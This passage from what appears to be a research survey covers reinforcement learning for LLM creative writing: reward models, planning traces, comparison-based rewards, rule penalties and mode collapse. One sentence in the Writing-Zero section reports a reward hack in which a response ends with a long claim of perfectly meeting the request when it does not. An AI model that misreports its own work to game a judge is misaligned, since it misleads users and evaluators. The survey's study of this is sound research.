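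Larger reward models may help. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that the reward model's size strongly affected the quality of the model trained with it, even when the reward model was already the larger of the two. It also found that a reward model's accuracy on familiar kinds of test pairs did not alone predict how well it would work in training. NVIDIA trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters for *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), and reports that the smaller ones scored responses more on style than on overall quality. Skywork and ArmoRM, with about 8 billion parameters each, are near the small end of that range.

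When Bhaskar and colleagues had the reward model score the thinking trace as well as the response, the average score across seven tests fell from 42.1 to 36.4. They suggest that a reward model trained on finished responses can't reliably judge thinking traces.

A scorer designed for traces may do better. In *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o compare pairs of better and worse responses and write a checklist of what a writer should consider for each request. During training, a second model scored how well each trace covered the checklist. Good traces tend to come with good responses, so they rewarded only the part of the checklist score that the response's own score did not predict. In tests on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, judged by GPT-4.1, the method's win rate against ordinary training exceeded its loss rate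 by 8 to 11 percentage points. The tests used general requests, so the method's effect on fiction is unknown.

### Which requests to train on

Harder, more conversational training requests also seem to work better, at least for the thinking Llama. Bhaskar and colleagues took their 7,500 requests from a collection of real conversations. When they used UltraFeedback instead, a popular set with simpler requests, the model's chat score fell from 35.4 to 32.2 and its creative writing score from 80.9 to 78.0. With a random sample of the Tülu 3 data, which contains many mathematics problems and attempts to get around safety training, the scores were 25.5 and 76.4.

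Training on more requests of the same kind improved chat but not creative writing. As the number of requests increased from about 2,000 to 4,000 to 8,000, the chat score rose from 32.1 to 33.8 to 35.4, while the writing score went from 80.9 to 81.2 and back to 80.9. Either the model had learned all it could about stories from this reward after the first 2,000 requests, or the judge could not detect further improvement.

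Bhaskar and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of the two kinds of reward. They trained the warm-started thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B for 120 steps on chat requests, on mathematics problems with checkable answers, or on an even mixture of both.

| Training after SFT | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| Mathematics only | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |
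| Even mixture | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |
| Chat only | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |

The model thought before responding in every run, so only the training problems and their rewards differed. Mathematics training left its chat scores almost unchanged, while training with chat rewards raised them greatly. Training on the mixture kept most of the gain in mathematics and on WildBench, but less than half of the gain on AlpacaEval. The results suggest that practice at thinking isn't enough to improve open-ended responses, and that the reward has to depend on their quality. The researchers give no creative writing scores for this experiment, and 120 steps is very little training.

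### How the traces changed

Bhaskar and colleagues compared traces from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after GRPO to see what the models had learned about planning. They used GPT-4.1-mini to read the traces for WildBench's 1,024 requests, propose traits that seemed more common in one model than in the other, and then judge which trace in each pair showed each trait more strongly.

After SFT, the model mostly planned linearly, dividing the response into sections and subsections and working through a checklist. After GRPO, it tended to list the user's constraints and possible subtopics first, then group related ideas into themes before settling the details. It also went back to earlier parts of the plan to refine them or connect them with later points. When asked for a thread of tweets, for example, it listed the requirements, planned the order of the tweets, checked the plan against the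 requirements and noted what to change before responding.

*R2-Write* found that ordinary thinking models rarely check or revise when they write. The RLMT result suggests that rewarding only the response can encourage revision, even if no one shows the model how to revise. It's less clear that revision made the writing better. For the same model, GRPO increased the advantage of thinking by more than seven points on chat, but by only half a point in creative writing. WildBench's requests are also mostly for information, advice and practical documents, where a list of constraints is probably more useful than for a short story.

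Changing the length of the plan tests its value more directly, because the weights stay the same. The thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B normally produced traces of about 260 tokens. Bhaskar and colleagues either cut these off before 128 tokens or, whenever the model stopped before 513, added a sentence telling it to re-analyse the plan.

| Length of trace | Chat | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Under 128 tokens | 27.2 | 73.3 |
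| About 260 tokens (normal) | 35.4 | 80.9 |
| Over 512 tokens | 37.5 | 82.7 |

Cutting the model's plans short lowered its creative writing score by 7.6 points, so it clearly relied on them. Some of that loss may come from the interruption itself, because the model had not practised starting a response mid-plan. Longer plans helped a little, but even with more than 512 tokens of planning, the model scored below its non-thinking counterpart, which got 84.2. A model can therefore depend on its thinking trace without writing better than a similar model that never learned to use one.

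Reinforcement learning can lengthen or shorten thinking traces. They grew during training in the RLMT run on the Llama base model without a warm start. In *Thinking LLMs*, four rounds of training shortened them by 30% when the prompt asked for a draft with an evaluation and by 61% when it asked just for thoughts. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) used no reward model and instead rewarded traces for making a known reference answer more probable. On tasks whose answers a program can't check, the traces shrank to about ten tokens, including formatting, and never recovered, and thinking brought no apparent improvement.

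One possible reason is that the starting model had learned to answer without a trace, so short traces initially made the reference answer more probable and training reinforced them. Another is that a long answer gives the model room to reason as it writes, which makes a separate trace less necessary. This could also apply to stories and essays. A reward for matching one reference text differs greatly from a reward for pleasing readers, so the result doesn't contradict the gains from RLMT on chat.

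### What people preferred

Almost all of these results come from LLM judges, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a small human evaluation. They ranked three responses to each of 50 random WildBench requests without knowing which model had written which response. The responses came from the thinking and non-thinking versions of Llama-3.1-8B after GRPO, and from the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

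The thinking model ranked above its non-thinking counterpart for 31 of the 50 requests (62%) and above the larger model for 30 (60%). This supports the judges' verdict on chat only weakly, since 50 coin tosses would give at least 31 heads about 6% of the time.

People ranked the 70-billion-parameter model above the non-thinking one for 60% of the requests, although the LLM judge had given it a much lower score on the full WildBench test (16.3 against 33.2). The larger model's responses were often very short, such as a list of places to visit with a few words on each, and the judge may have penalised this more than people did. With only 50 requests, the disagreement could also be due to chance.

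The evaluation used general requests, so it provides little evidence about stories. In the same pair of models, thinking lowered the creative writing score from 84.2 to 80.9. People would need to read and compare the two models' stories to establish whether that loss is real.

### Larger models

Bhaskar and colleagues trained no models larger than 8 billion parameters because they lacked the hardware. Other developers have since used preference rewards on larger models, and the gains on open-ended tests are often large.

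The clearest result for writing comes from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), which trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. After a small amount of SFT, the model scored 41.1% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard v2. Reinforcement learning with a reward model raised this to 69.1%. The researchers had trained the reward model to reach correct verdicts and give sound reasons for them. Using this reward model produced a 7% gain in creative writing over using one trained on verdicts alone. They think this is because creative requests often contain constraints, such as a required element or a strict word limit, that a superficial evaluation can miss.

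NVIDIA trained its 8- and 14-billion-parameter thinking models with rewards from a 72-billion-parameter reward model, which was given only the final response. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that ArenaHard scores rose from 71.7 to 89.9 for the smaller model and from 76.9 to 93.1 for the larger. But scores on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, fell from 66.3 to 45.5 for the smaller model and from 69.8 to 56.2 for the larger.

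RLMT also made models worse at following instructions. During GRPO, the thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 72.3 to 57.1 on IFEval, and the non-thinking version fell from 70.8 to 61.2. A reward model that predicts what people like may not penalize a response for using a forbidden comma or exceeding a word limit.

This loss in instruction following is avoidable. NVIDIA next trained the models on instructions that a program could check, and rewarded the quality of a response only if it had followed them. IFEval scores rose to 83.3 for the smaller model and 81.3 for the larger, while ArenaHard scores fell by about three points. For the later models in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA trained on instructions first and found that preference rewards then had a negligible effect on how well the model followed them.

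The last stage of training can also lower chat scores. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter thinking model scored 69.1 on AlpacaEval after SFT and 78.6 after DPO, but 74.2 after reinforcement learning on a mixture of checkable problems and chat. The later version 3.1 scored 69.1, the same as Olmo 3 after SFT. They list AlpacaEval among their noisier tests, but its variance of about 1.2 between evaluations is too small to explain these drops.

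These before-and-after scores show that preference rewards can improve the responses of larger thinking models, but not how much the thinking contributed. To measure that, a replication of RLMT at this scale would need to train a non-thinking twin of each thinking model and check that the twin doesn't start thinking. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with thinking turned off. The model drifted towards its thinking mode anyway, because responses that resembled thinking tended to earn higher rewards. If the same happens with stories, the twin will start planning inside its responses, and the comparison will underestimate how much thinking helps.

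## How have rewards and reasoning traces been designed for writing?

RLMT raised small models' writing scores, but its general reward model did little to make their planning more useful for stories. Other researchers have designed rewards specifically for writing, or constructed better reasoning traces for a model to imitate. Since writing has no single correct answer to check against, each method needs another reference, such as a competing text or a novelist's published chapter.

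### A rival text to beat

A judge that scores one text at a time often can't distinguish between two competent ones, and a model learns little when all its attempts get the same score. *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead has the judge compare each response with a reference text. The model earns 1 if its response wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it loses. To counter judges' bias towards the first text, the model's response always goes second, which makes winning a little harder and avoids judging every pair twice.

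The reference responses get harder to beat as the model improves. Before training, the model and four stronger ones, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, respond to each request, and a grader ranks the responses. Training first compares the model's new responses with the lowest-ranked reference, which is about as good as the model's early responses. Whenever a new response is better than the reference, the next-ranked response becomes the reference for that request. Lei and colleagues kept only the 3,000 requests on which the best response from another model had the largest lead over the model's own, because the model had the most room to improve on these.

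They started from small models already fine-tuned on writing and trained them with PPO. The table shows how different rewards changed the WritingBench score of the Qwen2.5-7B version.

| Further training | WritingBench |
|---|---|
| None | 83.71 |
| SFT on the reference texts | 84.23 |
| Reinforcement learning, each response scored alone | 84.50 |
| Reinforcement learning against the best reference for each request | 82.51 |
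| Reinforcement learning against the model's own earlier responses | 86.80 |
| Reinforcement learning against Qwen-Plus's responses | 86.98 |
| Reinforcement learning against progressively better references | 87.23 |

(The runs with a fixed type of reference used only one of the two collections of requests, so they aren't exactly comparable with the last row.)

Training the model only against the best reference left it worse than before. It rarely won at first, so almost every attempt received no reward. The model's own earlier responses worked about as well as references as Qwen-Plus's did, which suggests that a reference's quality matters less than whether the model can beat it. Gradually increasing the difficulty seems to matter less than the comparison itself, since the score was still 86.51 when Lei and colleagues mixed the references instead of ordering them.

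*R2-Write* found a similar advantage for comparisons when training Qwen3-8B with PPO. The model reached 73.42 on WritingBench when the judge scored responses alone and 78.42 when the judge compared them with references. Some of that advantage may come from the references, which show the judge what a good response looks like.

Writing-RL also raised the Qwen model's score on EQ-Bench's creative writing test from 70.24 to 73.19, and a Llama model's from 77.70 to 82.67. Lei and colleagues varied the references, the requests and the judge, but not whether the model thinks first, so the gains don't show whether thinking first improves writing.

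The rival text can also come from the model itself. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) first trained a judge that reads a request and two responses, writes down what matters for that request, criticises both responses and scores each from 0 to 10. People had already chosen the better response in each training pair, so the judge's scores could be checked even though the writing had no correct answer. The judge earned 1 for scoring the preferred response higher and −1 for scoring it lower, which is in effect RLVR. *Writing-Zero* then used the judge to train the writing model.

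The judge's first examples came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored the first response in a pair higher about 60% of the time. To limit this bias, Jia and colleagues showed Claude 1,000 pairs in both orders and kept the 500 that it judged correctly both times.

To train the writer, their algorithm samples several responses to a request, picks one at random as a temporary reference, and compares the others with it. A response that wins gets an advantage of +1, and one that doesn't gets −1. For example, if four stories have a clear order of quality, training reinforces only the best one when the second-best is the reference, but reinforces three when the worst is. A mediocre story will sometimes win because the reference happens to be worse, but over many draws the better stories win more often. The standard also rises as the model improves, because the reference is always one of its own recent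 responses.

Jia and colleagues report that Writing-Zero improved steadily and resisted reward hacking better than a model trained on separate scores. They describe one hack in which a response ends with a long explanation of how perfectly it meets the request, even when it doesn't. They trained Writing-Zero from a base model and Writing-R1 from a model that had already learned to think. Because the two had different starting points, comparing them would not isolate the effect of thinking.

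### Rewards for several qualities at once

A single quality score can hide whether a text meets requirements such as length. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) used three rewards to train the base version of Qwen2.5-32B to write texts of up to several thousand words.

The first reward is for length. Another model estimates how long the response should be, for example 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. Any length in that range earns 1, and a shorter response earns its length divided by the lower limit, so 1,350 words would earn 0.5. The second reward comes from a reward model trained on human preferences about writing. The third checks that the response has the right format and penalises repetition, since a model could otherwise reach 3,000 words by repeating the same paragraph. GRPO computes an advantage for each reward separately and averages the three advantages,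 which prevents the reward with the largest numbers from dominating.

Wu, Bai and colleagues ran this training with and without thinking. They tested the models on WritingBench and on Arena-Write, their own set of 100 requests. For Arena-Write, a judge compares each response with those of six other models.

| Model | WritingBench (out of 10) | Arena-Write (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without thinking | 8.04 | 668 |
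| Reinforcement learning with thinking | 8.12 | 1221 |
| The same, after extra pre-training on books, reports and papers | 8.69 | 1447 |

The measured effect of thinking differs greatly between the two tests. A lead of 553 Elo points corresponds to winning about 96% of comparisons, whereas a difference of 0.08 on a ten-point scale is negligible. The tests also give conflicting results for other models. DeepSeek-V3 scored 7.95 on WritingBench, slightly below the non-thinking model, but its Elo rating was 1236.

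Length may explain part of the gap. Two-fifths of the Arena-Write requests call for more than 2,000 words, and the thinking model was better at reaching the right length. The choice of judge is a more serious problem. Wu, Bai and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B both as the base for their writing reward model and as the judge for Arena-Write. The thinking model had learned to get higher scores from the reward model, so a closely related judge would probably prefer it even if other readers did not.

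Early in training, the thinking model's writing reward was close to zero because the model had to learn the format and how to use a plan, but it later overtook the non-thinking model's reward. Its reasoning traces grew longer and then levelled off, perhaps because drafting whole paragraphs in advance uses up space without improving the result.

Averaging rewards may favour a response that breaks the user's instructions if its writing reward is high enough. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for an advertising slogan that starts with "X" and has no more than 15 words. A slogan that breaks these rules can still get a slightly higher writing score than one that follows them.

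RLMR has a second model check whether each response obeys every rule in the request. It then subtracts a penalty from the responses that don't, and makes the penalty just large enough to leave all of them below the group's average:

penalty = (n × highest score among rule-breakers + n × gap − sum of all scores) ÷ (n − k)

Here n is the number of responses, k is the number that break a rule, and the gap is how far below the average the best rule-breaker must fall. Suppose three responses score 7, 8 and 4, the one with 8 breaks a rule, and the gap is 1. The penalty is (24 + 3 − 19) ÷ 2, or 4. The scores become 7, 4 and 4, with an average of 5. Without the penalty, GRPO would have reinforced the rule-breaker most strongly. With it, only the response that scored 7 gets a positive advantage. (If every response breaks a rule, the formula divides by zero, and RLMR discards the group.)

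Liao and colleagues compared this method with simpler rewards on Qwen2.5-32B. ComplexBench tests requests that combine several constraints.

| Reward | WritingBench | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 74.78% | 83.36% |
| Writing quality only | 7.05 | 68.42% | 80.41% |
| Rule checks only | 5.73 | 83.94% | 82.77% |
| Fixed average of both | 7.13 | 73.91% | 84.04% |
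| RLMR's penalty | 7.34 | 77.83% | 87.14% |
| RLMR's penalty, with uninformative groups removed | 7.93 | 79.04% | 86.65% |

Rewarding only writing quality made the model worse at following instructions, as preference rewards did in RLMT and in NVIDIA's models. Its responses also grew to an average of more than 1,400 tokens, which makes word limits hard to meet. Rewarding only the rules made the writing worse. The penalty avoided both problems and accounts for all of RLMR's gain on IFEval. But most of RLMR's lead over the fixed average on WritingBench appeared only when the researchers also removed groups from which the model could learn little, such as those whose responses all scored very high or all scored very low.

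The human results are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests, which is that experts preferred RLMR in 72.75% of comparisons. In the detailed results, which cover 200 requests and allow ties, RLMR won 45.5% of comparisons with the model trained only on writing quality and 33.5% of those with the fixed average. The 72.75% may be the sum of 45.5% and half of the remaining 54.5%, which counts ties as half a win but is correct only if RLMR never lost.

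Liao and colleagues tested RLMR on models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, including one distilled from R1, but did not compare training with and without thinking.

### A chapter that already exists

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, rewarded planning without a judge. They took 30 novels published in or after 2024 and had a model plan the next chapter at different points in each. A good plan should make the novelist's actual chapter easier to predict.

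The planner receives a sketch of the whole story, a summary of what has happened so far, notes on the three main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about this material and writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the same model then measures the real chapter's perplexity, which falls as the model assigns higher probability to the text, with and without the plan:

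improvement = (1 − perplexity with the plan ÷ perplexity without it) × 100

The planner's reward is 0 if its plan improves prediction of the real chapter by less than 0.05%, 0.5 if the improvement is between 0.05% and 1%, 0.9 if it is between 1% and 2%, and 1 above that. The thresholds are low because a plan helps only a little in predicting a novelist's exact words. Before training, plans from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model made the real chapter very slightly harder to predict.

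When researchers used a similar reward to train models on long answers, the traces shrank to almost nothing. One difference may be that Gurung and Lapata trained only the planner. The model that writes the chapter is frozen, so it can't learn to do without a plan, and the planner can earn a reward only by writing a useful one. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) later used the same task.

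This design also allows a direct test of thinking, because the same model can write the chapter with no plan, a plan generated before training, or one generated after training. Gurung and Lapata asked people who work in creative writing to compare the chapters, with 20 comparisons for each pair of methods.

| Comparison | Overall | Plot | Characters | Creativity | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
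| Untrained plan over no plan | 66.7% | 72.2% | 68.8% | 57.1% | 66.7% |
| Trained plan over no plan | 76.5% | 52.9% | 46.7% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| Trained plan over untrained plan | 64.7% | 62.5% | 61.5% | 70.6% | 58.8% |

These are some of the most encouraging results for thinking, since people judged the stories and only the plan changed, but the samples are tiny. The overall preference for trained over untrained plans matches 11 votes out of 17. If readers had no preference, trained plans would get at least that many votes about 17% of the time. The results for individual qualities are even less certain, but trained plans seem to have helped creativity and language much more than plot or characters, the opposite of what one might expect from planning.

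The advantage was also smaller with a 3-billion-parameter model. Better prediction is only a rough guide to better writing, since the correlation between improvement in perplexity and readers' preferences was 0.33 across 60 comparisons. In early trials, readers almost always preferred the novelist's real chapter to any of the models' versions.

### Traces built backwards from good texts

Published texts rarely come with a record of how their authors planned them. In *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, Wang, Que and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct such plans, again using perplexity, by looking for the trace that would make a known good text most probable given the request.

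The search works like this:

1. A language model writes a rough trace for the request, and the method divides it into segments.
2. For one segment, the model proposes several more detailed versions. It can see the finished text, but the prompt tells it not to copy from it.
3. The method inserts each version into the trace and measures the perplexity of the finished text.
4. It keeps the version with the lowest perplexity, or the original if none is better, and moves on to another segment.
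5. It stops when the perplexity is low enough or it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

The search produces training data without changing any weights, and a separate model then learns from that data through SFT. Wang and colleagues created 20,000 traces this way for texts from Reddit's writing forums, out-of-copyright books and public collections of responses. They added 17,000 traces on subjects such as mathematics and code, then trained the base version of Qwen3-8B on the mixture.

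They then removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed. The table gives the average over WritingBench's six fields, calculated from their scores, and the result for literature and art.

| Training data | Average | Literature and art |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 71.8 | 70.6 |
| Rough traces, without the search | 68.0 | 65.7 |
| Traces without phrases such as "Hmm" and "Wait" | 69.3 | 62.0 |
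| No literature, art or everyday-life examples | 70.8 | 69.8 |
| No reconstructed traces or their texts | 62.7 | 57.7 |

The search raised the score by almost four points with the same requests and texts, so better traces seem to produce better scores. The last row can't show whether traces are better than none, because it removes the good texts along with their traces. Training on the texts alone would have tested this, but Wang and colleagues don't report such a run.

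The score for literature and art is also hard to explain. It fell by 8.5 points without reflective phrases such as "Hmm", but by less than one point without the literary examples. Either the phrases matter far more than practice with literature, or the scores for individual fields are not very reliable.

Perplexity can also reward a trace for mentioning details, such as a character's name or a surprise ending, that make the finished text more probable but that no writer could have derived from the request. The instruction not to copy reduces this risk but can't remove it, because the model has the finished text when it writes the trace. By contrast, Gurung and Lapata's planner is given only a synopsis, not the real chapter.

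*COIG-Writer* (2025) had people reconstruct the reasoning behind finished texts. One hundred university students worked backward from popular Chinese texts in 51 genres, writing a request that could have led to each text and explaining the choices behind the text, from structure and tone to possible revisions. After expert review, the dataset had 1,665 examples.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these examples, alone or mixed with general reasoning data. Evaluators compared the resulting texts with those of a model trained on 20,000 general examples, without knowing which model had written each text.

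| Training data | Wins in Chinese | Wins in English |
|---|---|---|
| Writing examples only | 35.78% | 23.51% |
| With 2,000 general examples | 42.16% | 30.03% |
| With 10,000 general examples | 50.00% | 42.21% |
| With 20,000 general examples | 62.75% | 46.46% |

With enough general data, the writing examples clearly helped in Chinese but not in English. The English result is close enough to 50% that they may not have done any harm either. The model trained only on the writing examples answered about 12% of the English requests in Chinese.

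The researchers conclude that each writing example needs about twelve general ones. The experiment can't establish this ratio, because the larger mixtures also contained more training data overall, and only the largest had as many general examples as the comparison model (20,000). The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the students' accounts of the writing process. The comparison model was trained on neither the accounts nor the texts, so the improvement in Chinese could have come from training on 1,665 good pieces of Chinese writing alone.

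### Traces with criticism and revision

Because its pilot study found little revision in writing traces, *R2-Write* created traces that contain a complete draft followed by criticism of the draft.

One method for creating reasoning traces uses one model as a writer and another as a judge. The writer drafts a response, and the judge scores it against a list of criteria for that request and explains what is wrong. The writer then restates this feedback as its own thoughts, such as noticing that the ending ignores part of the request and deciding how to fix it. It rewrites the response, and the judge scores it again. The method adds the new thoughts to the trace only if the score rises. The loop ends when the response is good enough or after three rounds.

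The finished training example starts with the writer's initial thoughts and first draft, continues with the successful criticisms, and ends with the final version as the response. It reads as if a single writer had found both the problems and their solutions.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 3,000 of these examples and then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 more requests. The reward for the response came from comparing it with a reference text, as in Writing-RL. They also added a process reward for the trace. A language model picks out each passage of criticism and asks three questions about it. Did it identify a real problem? Did the proposed solution fit the criteria? Did the final response carry it out? The passage earns +1 if all three answers are yes and −1 otherwise, and the process reward is the average over all passages. If the response at least ties with the reference, the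 total is:

total reward = 0.25 × reward for the response + 0.75 × process reward

If the response loses, the total is zero, so the model can't earn anything for thoughtful criticism that leads to a bad text.

Because the process reward is weighted so heavily, a response that beats its reference but has only useless criticism in its trace gets 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, whereas it would have got zero if it had lost. Training therefore discourages some good responses because of how the model reached them. However, the process reward also shortened the traces by about 20%, which suggests that it removed a lot of pointless self-criticism.

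The table shows how each kind of training changed Qwen3-8B's score on WritingBench.

| Training | WritingBench |
|---|---|
| None | 71.84 |
| SFT on the revised texts, without traces | 76.70 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 78.42 |
| SFT on a larger model's ordinary traces and responses | 78.82 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 80.22 |
| SFT on the traces with revision | 80.71 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 82.22 |
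| The same, with the process reward | 83.80 |

The full method gained 12.0 points, and reinforcement learning without any new traces gained 6.6, more than half of that. Much of the improvement therefore came from training on writing with a suitable reward, for which the traces Qwen3-8B already produced were enough.

The best evidence for the new traces comes from comparing two models trained on the same revised texts. The model trained with traces scored 80.71, compared with 76.70 for the one trained without them. Since the final texts were the same, the four-point difference should come from the thinking. Simply turning thinking on had a much smaller effect in the pilot study.

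It is less clear how much of that effect comes from revision itself. Training on ordinary traces from a larger model brought the score to 78.82, only 1.9 points below training on traces with revision, and the two training sets also differed in their responses. After reinforcement learning without the process reward, the difference was 2.0 points.

The researchers had a language model classify the revisions that improved responses on WritingBench. About 70% made the text clearer, more complete or deeper in some general way, while only 20% corrected facts or logic and 10% brought the text closer to the request. Corrections were more common in research reports, where the model could compare its statements with source material. The researchers had instead expected the revisions to help by fixing definite errors, such as a contradiction or a missed requirement, because they reasoned that a model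 could find these much as it finds errors in a calculation.

### Language models as both teacher and examiner

Language models provided most of these rewards and most of the test results, so a bias shared by both could be mistaken for better writing.

As precautions, Lei and colleagues used Qwen-Plus for the reward and other models for the tests, and they repeated the training with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The average over three tests hardly changed (84.30 against 84.49). But the model that scores WritingBench had also ranked their references and helped choose their training requests, so that test was not fully independent. The gains in creative writing are more convincing because a different judge scored them.

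Checking the judge against people before training also has limits. For *R2-Write*, three experts reviewed the scores that language models had given to 100 texts and agreed with about 90% of them. The experts could see each score and the reasons for it, and accepting a reasonable-sounding verdict is easier than reaching it independently. The texts also came from an ordinary model, and the judge may be much less reliable on texts from a model that has been trained for hundreds of steps on the judge's scores.

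WritingBench scores are not comparable between papers. LongWriter-Zero scored 8.69 out of 10 in its own paper, but 82.92 out of 100 in Lei and colleagues' tests and 76.56 in those for *R2-Write*. The score of the best Qwen2.5-7B model from Writing-RL also fell between papers, from 87.23 to 78.20. Wang and colleagues mention that the benchmark's newer scoring method gives different results from the original, which may explain some of these differences and means that a change in scoring can affect results as much as a new training method.

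People compared finished texts in several of these projects. Annotators preferred LongWriter-Zero to R1 and to a much larger Qwen model, although they declared more ties than GPT-4.1 did as a judge and gave LongWriter-Zero a lower win rate. In a comparison on 100 requests, Lei and colleagues' annotators also preferred the models trained with Writing-RL. These results suggest that the training improved the writing, but they don't show how much the thinking contributed.

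Only Gurung and Lapata asked readers to compare the same writer with and without a plan, using 20 comparisons. The two models that *R2-Write* trained on the same revised texts, one with traces and one without, would be good candidates for a larger test. If readers couldn't tell which model wrote better, the four-point difference would reflect how the judge scores more than the quality of the writing.

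## Does reasoning training make a model's writing less varied?

A model's writing score can rise because it has learned to write many different good stories or because it now repeats a single good one. The mathematics of reinforcement learning gives some reason to expect a loss of variety, and suggests that rewarding pleasing stories should reduce variety more than rewarding correct answers.

### What a reward does to two good stories

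Reinforcement learning often maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training:

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a fixed prompt, the best possible result has a known form:

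π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β)

The ideal model's probability for each response y is thus the reference model's probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward r(y) and rescaled so that the probabilities of all responses add up to 1.

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write a story about a lighthouse keeper and one about a bus driver. A reward model gives the lighthouse story 1.0 and the bus story 0.8, and β is 0.1. The ratio between their probabilities becomes exp(0.2 ÷ 0.1), or about 7.4, so the ideal model writes the lighthouse story 88% of the time and the bus story 12%. The split would be only 55 to 45 if β were 1, and 98 to 2 if β were 0.05.

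*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to explain why trained models repeat themselves. "Mode collapse" means that a model's outputs shrink to one or a few clusters of similar responses. With a weak penalty, such as a β of 0.001, the ideal model has in effect a single response. On this account, the objective itself causes the loss of variety, and a better training algorithm would only bring the model closer to this ideal.

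This is a particular problem for stories, where general reward models do little better than guessing but still give competing texts different scores. Training will then nearly eliminate the bus driver because of a difference in score that most readers would not recognise.

### When every correct answer earns the same reward

RLVR gives every correct answer a reward of 1. The exponential factor is the same for all of them, so the exact optimum keeps their original proportions. If a model solves a problem by algebra 90% of the time and by drawing a diagram 10% of the time, and both always work, the optimal trained model still splits its solutions 90 to 10.

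So when correct answers earn equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities is the same in the ideal trained model as in the reference model. If the reference model is much more likely to give one kind of correct answer than another, the ideal trained model will be too. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that lowering β doesn't change this ratio.

Real training may not keep even those proportions. In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) analyse two common training methods and conclude that both increase the probability of the more common correct reasoning traces relative to the rarer correct ones. The first is GRPO, in an idealised version that ignores the randomness of sampling. The second is the method used in STaR, an earlier system, which samples many traces and fine-tunes the model on those that reach the right answer.

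For STaR, the mechanism is easy to follow. A trace that the model writes more often also appears more often among the examples it learns from, so each round raises its probability more. For two correct traces a and b, Luyten and van der Schaar derive:

rate of change of log(p_a ÷ p_b) = (p_a − p_b) ÷ ρ

Here p_a and p_b are the probabilities of the two traces, and ρ is the total probability of all correct traces. If a has a probability of 0.5, b has 0.3 and wrong answers have the remaining 0.2, the rate is (0.5 − 0.3) ÷ (0.5 + 0.3), or 0.25. The difference between p_a and p_b then grows, which speeds up the process. Two traces with exactly equal probabilities would stay equal, but any small accidental difference starts the process.

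DPO behaves differently in their analysis. It pulls the ratio between two correct traces back towards the ratio in the reference model.

Chance can also remove rare approaches. If a model uses an approach in 2% of its attempts, and GRPO samples a group of 16 attempts per problem, the approach appears in only about 28% of groups. In the rest, GRPO has no example of it to reinforce.

These results concern problems with right answers. Pure RLVR doesn't reward the model for stories, so the formulas don't predict what will happen to them. Any change in the stories has to be a side effect of training on those problems, because the same weights produce both the solutions and the stories.

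### Is the target or the training to blame?

Researchers disagree about why models collapse. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes collapse to the way training moves a model towards the ideal distribution of responses. GRPO and related methods minimise the "reverse" divergence from this target, which penalises a model heavily for writing things the target makes unlikely but much less for leaving out things the target makes likely. A model that can't match the target exactly may therefore produce only one kind of good response. The paper proposes training the model to reduce the squared difference between the distribution of responses in each group and the distribution that their rewards imply.

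Against arguments like this, GX-Chen and colleagues say that the target itself is often narrow. In the earlier example, a model that matched the target perfectly would still write the lighthouse story 88% of the time. They also find that switching to the "forward" form of the penalty doesn't reliably help, because this also changes the target, and the new target may be just as narrow.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the goal of maximising average reward itself. The penalty for moving away from the reference model counters this effect without removing its cause, so developers have to tune the penalty carefully.

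These explanations are compatible, and an experiment could measure how much each contributes. The formula predicts the ratio between the probabilities of any two responses whose rewards and reference probabilities are known. If a fully trained model wrote the lighthouse story 88% of the time, as the formula predicts, the target would explain all of the lost variety. At 99%, something in the training process would have to explain the rest.

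Developers often respond to collapse by adding a bonus for randomness, but Luyten and van der Schaar explain why this may not be enough. The usual bonus rewards entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many different texts. Entropy doesn't depend on what the texts are about, so a hundred lighthouse stories with different wording count as a hundred different outputs. To reward differences in content, a developer has to add a measure of how similar two texts are.

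### Thirteen versions of one model

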